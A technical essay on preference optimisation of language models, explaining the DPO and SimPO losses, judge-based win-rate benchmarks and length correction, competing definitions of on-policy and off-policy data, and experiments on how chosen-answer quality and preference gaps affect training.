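# Off-policy supervision and on-policy stability in preference optimisation of language models

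## Preference pairs, DPO and SimPO

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The model learns from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude all went through some form of this stage.

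Choosing where the answers come from is difficult for small models. A model with one to three billion parameters tends to write uniformly weak answers, so it learns little from a comparison between two of them. A larger model writes better answers, but these can differ so much from the small model's own that they destabilise its training. *ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid both problems by training the small model to revise its own drafts. The severity of these problems depends on the loss function, the formula that turns a pair of answers into a change in the model.

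### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers borrow a term from reinforcement learning and call the model under training the policy, $\pi_\theta$. It is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and because such products become tiny, the usual quantity is the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

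$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. No term in the sum is above zero, so longer answers tend to get lower totals. If every token has probability one half, an answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of about −139 and an answer of 400 tokens has one of about −277, a difference due to length and not quality.

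### Rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of good example answers. Comparisons add information about what to avoid, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The preference can come from human raters, another language model or votes on web posts.

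To learn from such verdicts one needs a theory of how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, which is what makes DPO possible. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

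A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers commonly take the SFT model, add an output layer that returns a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

### How DPO removes the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to score higher. The quantity to maximise is

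$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

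Their method, DPO, begins from the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why by rewriting the objective so that the policy appears only in its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical. The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

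The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and since the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains contains only the ideal policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy in the place of the ideal one and fit it to the recorded choices:

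$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the chosen answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the rejected answer's. Training averages the loss over all pairs. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling while it runs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference model. This implicit penalty is weaker than the original, which covered everything the policy might write, because each term of the loss measures only two answers.

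DPO is more convenient than PPO but performed slightly worse in a comparison by Ivison and colleagues. With the same starting model and the same five preference datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with its largest lead in coding.

The formula does not specify where the two answers come from. In the original recipe, the reference model generates two answers per prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the model is trained on these pairs. Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to reuse public datasets instead. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. This SFT warm-up is now routine when the answers come from stronger models.

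### SimPO

DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model. When the finished model writes an answer, no reference model takes part, and only the policy's own probabilities count. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that training should therefore act on those probabilities directly, and they defined the reward as the average log-probability per token, times a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

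Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. The target is soft, since the loss keeps falling beyond it, but more slowly. SimPO's $\beta$ is not comparable with DPO's because per-token averages are so much smaller than totals. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

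Both parts improved SimPO's results in the ablations. On a Mistral 7B model that the team had fine-tuned itself, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate (a benchmark score explained below) of 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the target margin, SimPO's win rate fell to 16.8%. Without the division by length, it fell to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. As the target margin $\gamma$ increased, the policy ranked more unseen pairs correctly, but the win rate first rose and then fell.

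### One pair under both losses

In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is "It is Canberra." and the rejected answer is "Sydney." We assume the chosen answer has four tokens, the rejected one has two, and training has been running for a while. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Reference model, total | Policy, total | Policy, per token |
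|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Canberra. (chosen) | 4 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Sydney. (rejected) | 2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

For DPO, the chosen answer's log-probability is 0.6 higher under the policy than under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is 0.2 lower, a difference of 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.08)\approx 0.654$. Before training, the loss was $\log 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair because the policy and reference model were identical.

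For SimPO, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $2(-0.6)-2(-0.8)-1=-0.6$, and the loss is about 1.037, down from about 1.387 at the start. The chosen answer leads by 0.2 per token, below the target of $\gamma/\beta=0.5$.

DPO's implicit reward already ranks this pair correctly, yet the policy still gives "Sydney." a probability of 20% and the correct answer 9%. The log-probability margin, the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, is therefore −0.8. Such disagreement between the implicit reward and the plain probabilities is common. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, and in almost half of them the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability.

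If both answers become a hundred times longer and every per-token figure stays the same, SimPO's loss does not change. DPO's difference grows from 0.8 to 80 and its loss drops to about 0.0003, so the pair contributes almost nothing more to training. DPO sums over tokens, so small per-token shifts add up to a large difference over a long answer. Subtracting the reference model's totals offsets only part of this length effect. In the SimPO experiments, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.34 after SimPO, 0.59 after DPO and 0.82 after SimPO without the division by length.

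Doing without a reference model saved SimPO about 20% of running time and 10% of peak memory per processor in a test by Meng and colleagues, although a DPO implementation that computes the reference probabilities separately can use as little memory. But nothing in SimPO's loss pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this leaves a model freer to collapse or drift, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. Meng and colleagues conceded the possibility in principle, but in their own runs the KL divergence stayed reasonably small, which they credited to low learning rates and varied data. They also suspected that a weak reference model is a poor one to stay close to, which is a fair point for small models.

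The SimPO paper presented SimPO as clearly stronger than DPO, by up to 6.4 points on one benchmark. But *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later found that the two perform similarly when both are well tuned, so a gap between them in any single study may be due as much to settings as to the formula.

### How a judge model's choices become win rates

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers use a strong language model to judge the answers. Most of the evidence on small models comes from two benchmarks of this kind.

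AlpacaEval 2 compares a model with a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo receives both answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

The judge rates longer answers more highly. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero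 and recompute the average to get the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

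Arena-Hard is harder and more technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500. The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge generates its own answer before rating the two candidates on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, giving 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley–Terry fit converts these into a win rate, using the same mathematics as the reward model but comparing whole models instead of single answers. Because the prompts and baseline differ, a 30% win rate on Arena-Hard is not equivalent to 30% on AlpacaEval 2.

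The plain Arena-Hard score doesn't correct for length either, but style control does. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method for Chatbot Arena by adding differences in length and formatting (headers, bold text, lists) to the Bradley–Terry regression, and found that length had by far the strongest effect. Li and colleagues applied the method to Arena-Hard and tried to game it. Instructing Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its plain score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8%, below the ordinary version's 41.7%.

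These corrections rest on observed correlations, which LMSYS acknowledges as a weakness. Some answers are longer because they are better, for example when they spell out the reasoning, and a regression can remove some of the credit for that along with the credit for padding. The corrections also don't account for other factors that may influence a judge. GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of such judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A gain of a few points on either benchmark is therefore good evidence that a judge model prefers the new answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are more correct.

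## What makes a response on-policy or off-policy

The original DPO recipe takes both answers from the reference model, but the common shortcut is to take them from a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 other models. Researchers call answers from the reference model on-policy and answers from such a dataset off-policy. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where they have a stricter meaning, and papers on language models use them in at least three ways.

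### Two definitions by origin

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy only if the current policy generated them. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls an algorithm "off-policy" if it can learn from actions chosen by another policy, including an earlier version of the current one. A sample therefore stops being on-policy as soon as an update changes the model.

Taken literally, this makes nearly all DPO data off-policy. Suppose a team samples two answers to each of 60,000 prompts from its SFT model and then trains on these pairs in batches of 128. Only the first batch is strictly on-policy. By the last batch, the policy has been updated 468 times since it generated the answers.

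*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), a study of mixing on-policy and off-policy data, uses a looser definition that fits this practice. It counts an answer as on-policy if it comes from the policy under training or from the SFT checkpoint where training began, and as off-policy otherwise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly counts answers from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.

The looser definition makes sense if preference training changes the model so little that the starting checkpoint can stand in for the current policy. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. But the change can be large. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one round of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs more than doubled the average length of AlpacaEval 2 answers from Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral model.

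Even fresh samples seldom follow the policy's distribution exactly. Sun and colleagues, like Li and Khashabi, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and kept only the top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so their on-policy data come from a sharpened version of the policy.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the strict definition. It sorts training methods by where the training text comes from. Learning from the current policy's samples is on-policy, and learning from answers saved from an earlier policy is off-policy. A DPO run on the SFT model's own answers is therefore on-policy under Li and Khashabi's definition but off-policy under the survey's.

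### Static and resampled data

"Off-policy" is easy to confuse with "offline", which means learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data. Off-policy methods need not be offline, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that off-policy reinforcement learning often collects new data during training. The literature blurs the distinction by shortening "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", as *Humanline* (2025) openly does. This shorthand leaves out online off-policy and offline on-policy learning.

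| Who writes the answers | Fixed before training | Resampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy or its starting checkpoint | The SFT model answers every prompt once | The policy writes new answers after each round |
| Another model | A public dataset such as UltraFeedback | A stronger model answers new prompts between rounds |

Answers that the SFT model generates once, before preference training, are on-policy by the looser definition but static. As training proceeds, they still contain the starting model's mistakes, including ones the policy no longer makes, but none of the new ones it develops.

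Responses can be resampled more or less often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. At $s=1$, the newest version of the policy generates every batch. In the example with 60,000 prompts, refreshing once per pass over the data means $s=469$, and this schedule is usually called iterative DPO. Fully offline DPO never refreshes that model.

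*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that draws all its pairs from the starting policy with one that draws a new batch after each update. For the static learner, the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case; for the resampling learner, it grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many static pairs, but only a fixed number of additional resampled ones. The resampling learner gains because each update moves the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes the next batch more informative. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, sufficiently large batches and a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it gives little indication of the size of the gap for a real language model. The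 result is still a good reason not to assume that findings about resampled data apply to static data just because both are called "on-policy".

### A definition by probability

Yang and colleagues, who work on models that answer questions about images, call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold $\varepsilon$, wherever the answer came from. They do so because the KL penalty penalises the policy for favouring an answer that the reference model would almost never give. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, use the same definition, so the field has not settled on the survey's usage.

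A fixed probability threshold is hard to apply to whole answers. If every token has probability one half, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, though it may be typical of the model. A threshold low enough to include it would also include a 20-token answer in which every token had a probability of one in a thousand. The average log-probability per token, as in SimPO, is a better measure.

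### Hard cases

The three definitions disagree about many of the answers that people actually train on.

| Answer | Strict: current policy only | Looser: policy or SFT checkpoint | Probable under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT checkpoint's answer, used late in training | Off-policy | On-policy | Usually on-policy |
| A stronger model's answer that the policy finds probable | Off-policy | Off-policy | On-policy |
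| A stronger model's answer after SFT warm-up on it | Off-policy | Off-policy | Usually on-policy |
| A reviser's rewrite of the policy's draft | Off-policy | Off-policy | Depends on the changes |

A small policy may be likely to give the same answer as a stronger model such as GPT-4, for example "It is Canberra." Definitions based on origin label the policy's copy on-policy and GPT-4's copy off-policy, but both would produce the same DPO update, because the loss depends only on the text and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it. Origin makes a difference across the whole dataset, since samples from the policy contain its habits and errors about as often as it produces them, and a dataset from another source doesn't.

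Such overlap occurs in a minority of cases but is not rare. Sun and colleagues took 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared the probability of the policy's own answers with that of the dataset's answers. Across three models at several stages of training, the policy's own answer was more likely in 84% to 97% of comparisons. The dataset's answer was more likely in the rest, though in some cases this may be only because it was shorter.

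The two answers in a preference pair can come from different sources, so it is clearer to label each answer on-policy or off-policy than to label the pair. In one dataset that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built for *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, a stronger model wrote every chosen answer and the policy wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs can act on the policy's actual faults, because the rejected answers are its own, but the policy might never write the chosen answers itself. A pair in which the policy's answer is chosen over a weaker model's is also half on-policy, but it teaches something very different.

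**SFT warm-up on GPT-4V's corrections.** Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V, a model that can read images, to correct the policy's drafts with as few changes as possible. They regarded the corrected answers as off-policy at first, and as on-policy once they had fine-tuned the policy on them and the dataset's reference answers. The corrections still came from GPT-4V, but fine-tuning raised their probability under the policy, and the fine-tuned model became the new reference model for DPO.

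It also meant that the rejected answers came from an outdated checkpoint by the time DPO began, because the policy had written them before the warm-up. A warm-up can bring foreign answers closer to the policy while making the policy's own old answers less typical of it. DPO alone seems to do much less to bring foreign answers closer. After a round of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, Zephyr assigned a higher probability to its own new answers than to the dataset's in 90% of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, compared with 89% before.

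**A reviser's rewrite.** Chen and colleagues train a separate reviser that receives the prompt and the policy's draft and writes a better answer. This answer is off-policy by origin, even though the policy wrote the draft. Whether it is also off-policy by probability depends on what the reviser changes. A rewrite can keep almost all of the draft's words and still contain a few tokens that are very unlikely under the policy. Replacing one token of probability 0.9 with one of probability 0.001 lowers that token's log-probability by 6.8, and it may change the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

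Whether a response is on-policy also depends on the input. A rewrite may be improbable given the prompt alone but fairly probable given the prompt and the draft, because the policy can copy much of the draft. Zhang and colleagues' method has a similar problem, even though it uses no second model. Their policy writes the chosen answer from an image with an enlarged detail, then trains on that answer with the original image. They call the data on-policy by definition because the model wrote it, but the model might not often give the same answer to the original image.

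### Origin, probability and quality

An off-policy response doesn't have to come from a better model, although people often use the term that way. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models that ranges from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard down to Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B. GPT-4 then scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The usual paired version uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one.

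The chosen answer is therefore the best of four, which may not be very good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the winning answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judging by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare a randomly picked Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer with UltraFeedback's chosen answer on each of 805 prompts, and Llama's answers had a length-controlled win rate of 58.8%. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the policy, most of this off-policy data is worse than what it already writes. For a policy with one billion parameters, many of the same answers may well be better than what it usually writes.

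A response's probability doesn't indicate its quality either. A policy can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as in the example where it gave "Sydney." a higher probability than "It is Canberra." When Li and Khashabi filter UltraFeedback, they measure quality and "on-policiness" separately. They use a reward model for quality, and for on-policiness they add the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the SFT model. This sum favours short answers, but it does measure how likely the policy is to write the text.

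### Why the log-probability margin does not measure distance

The log-probability margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it measures something different from their sum. In the invented example below, every answer has 200 tokens, and the last column gives SimPO's loss with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Pair | Chosen, total | Rejected, total | Margin | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
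| Both answers from the policy | −120 | −120 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Both answers from a foreign model | −400 | −400 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Foreign chosen, policy's rejected | −400 | −120 | −280 | 3.82 |

The policy's own answers have an average log-probability of −0.6 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 55%. The foreign answers average −2.0, or 14%. The policy would almost never write the foreign pair, but both pairs have a margin of zero and the same SimPO loss. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair.

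Sun and colleagues found small average margins on foreign data when they trained Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average margin stayed close to zero during training, much as it did for each model's own pairs, while the margin on UltraFeedback pairs fluctuated more widely. This is probably because one model wrote both answers in each Llama pair, whereas two different models usually wrote the answers in an UltraFeedback pair. Sun and colleagues use the margin to measure diversity within a pair, which is reasonable, but averaging can hide large differences, since margins of +50 and −50 average to zero. To find out how far an answer lies from the policy, one has to compare that answer's own log-probability per token with the values for answers the policy writes itself.

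## How much each kind of pair can teach

ReAlign starts from the view that a small policy learns more from a stronger model's answers than from its own. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes offline preference data as high-quality answers, often from stronger models, that the policy is unlikely to write itself. This view assumes that a policy learns more from better answers, which is not obvious for DPO or SimPO. Both losses compare two answers, so the policy could be learning from the quality of the chosen answer or from its difference from the rejected one.

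### What a weak policy's samples contain

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are good. The chance that five samples contain at least one good answer is $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. With 60,000 prompts, about 2,900 get a good chosen answer, and for the other 57,000 the chosen answer is the least bad of five. For an even chance of at least one good answer, 69 samples per prompt are needed, and for a 95% chance, about 300. Real prompts also differ in difficulty, so the good answers cluster on the prompts the policy already answers best.

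Labels are also less reliable when the two answers have similar rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer's reward is higher by 0.1, the judge prefers it 52.5% of the time. Among 1,000 such pairs, 525 labels are right and 475 are wrong, a surplus of 50. With a reward gap of 2, 88.1% of the labels are right and the surplus is 762, about 15 times as large. This calculation treats each label as a random draw. But a reward model always labels a given pair the same way, so its mistakes on near-ties may come from a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, which more data won't average out.

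Choosing the best and worst of several samples widens the reward gap. If rewards follow a normal distribution, two random samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of five differ by 2.33. But if the standard deviation is 0.1, even the best-and-worst pair is labelled correctly only about 56% of the time.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise used for LFM2, Liquid AI's family of small models. The developers sampled five answers per prompt from the SFT checkpoint and added the answers already in the dataset. A jury of language models scored them all, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. An answer from the dataset could be the preferred one if it scored highest, but ties went to the model's own answers.

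Other developers discard close pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) suggests that selection methods favour large gaps because small ones can make gradients unstable, but argues that close pairs are useful with the right training.

### One step of DPO

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, combine these two problems in one formula. Let $f_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be the implicit reward that DPO gives an answer. After one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$, it changes by approximately

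$$2\alpha\,\big[P_w(y\mid x)-P_{w,\theta}(y\mid x)\big]\;p(x,y)\;\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^2$$

$P_w$ is how often the answer wins against the answers it is compared with in the data, and $P_{w,\theta}$ is the win rate predicted from the current policy's implicit rewards. The factor $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and answer occur together in the data, and the last factor is how strongly the parameters affect the answer's implicit reward.

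At the start of training, the predicted win rate is 50% for every answer. If an answer actually wins 88% of the time, the difference between its actual and predicted win rates is 0.38. Multiplying this difference by the answer's share of the samples gives 0.0038 if the share is 1%, and 0.19, or 50 times as much, if a stronger model supplies the answer in half of the samples. For an answer that wins only 52.5% of the time, the product is 0.0125 even when it makes up half of the samples.

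A stronger model can help by making good answers common, but good answers alone are not enough. If two excellent answers are each preferred half the time, the bracketed term is zero at the start of training, just as it is for two equally poor answers.

The theorem predicts no change for answers that never occur in the data. In a real network, training can still change the probabilities of these answers because answers share parameters. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose noticeably.

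They also found that, in a simplified model with numerical answers, best-of-$K$ sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the best, strengthened the gradient most when the policy was far from its target. In a test with an 8B language model, they replaced UltraFeedback's chosen answers with the best of the policy's own samples. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. After a second round, with new samples from the improved model, it won 58.6%.

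### Chosen quality against the gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* directly tests whether the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. The experiments start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. A reward model scored several answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers sorted the answers into five quality levels.

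When the best answer was always chosen, changing the rejected answer from the worst level to the second best lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the worst answer was always rejected, raising the chosen answer from the second-lowest level to the best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The second comparison is ambiguous because a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so the researchers built further datasets that varied the chosen answer's quality and the gap separately.

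| What changes | Mean score of chosen answers | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

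Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points of win rate, while a wider reward gap with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. Each extra point of reward in the chosen answer added 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point of gap. This is good evidence that strong chosen answers are valuable. But even the "small" gaps average more than 1.3, so the experiment doesn't cover the near-ties that a weak policy produces. The effect was also much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where better chosen answers added 0.7 points in the large-gap comparison and 2.8 in the small-gap one.

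The accompanying theory describes the policy that minimises DPO's loss when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the rejected answers, the result is $\pi_w$, so the policy can become as good as the source of its chosen answers but no better. In practice $\beta$ is often about 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. A kind of answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 over a kind equally common in both. Under this formula, the policy can therefore go well beyond the chosen answers in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones.

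A second theorem concerns pairs with a fixed chosen answer and a rejected answer freshly sampled from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, and the gradient is the difference between the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the chosen answers and its average over the policy's own samples. The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In the UltraFeedback experiment, DPO with fresh rejected answers reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen answers, which also suggests that nearly all of the learning from such pairs comes from the chosen answer.

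### Learning from two weak models

On some data, SFT harms a model and DPO improves it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained that model on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks was 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 59.0 after DPO on the pairs. They hypothesise that the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when neither answer is better than the model's own.

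A toy experiment shows how this can happen. The same Llama model normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three sections were preferred over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1. The model had learned to write more sections but not how many, much as one would expect from the formula with the tenth power.

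Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with about 265,000 prompts. A small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, with no judge comparing the two.

| Preference data | Loss | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
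| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | DPO | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | DPO | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | SimPO | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | DPO | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | DPO | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best pairs from two small models gave a slightly higher average score across 11 benchmarks than training on the original Tülu 3 pairs. The Tülu 3 pairs include answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o selected the preferred answer in each pair.

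However, Qwen 2.5 3B is stronger than Tülu on the MATH benchmark, where it scores 63.1 against Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may be partly ordinary learning from a better model. The 1.5B model is a cleaner test because it is weaker than Tülu on GSM8K, scoring 66.2 against 76.0. Training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5B model still raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

The chosen answer can also come from the policy itself. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7. The preference pairs improved the policy slightly even though they contained no answers better than its usual output.

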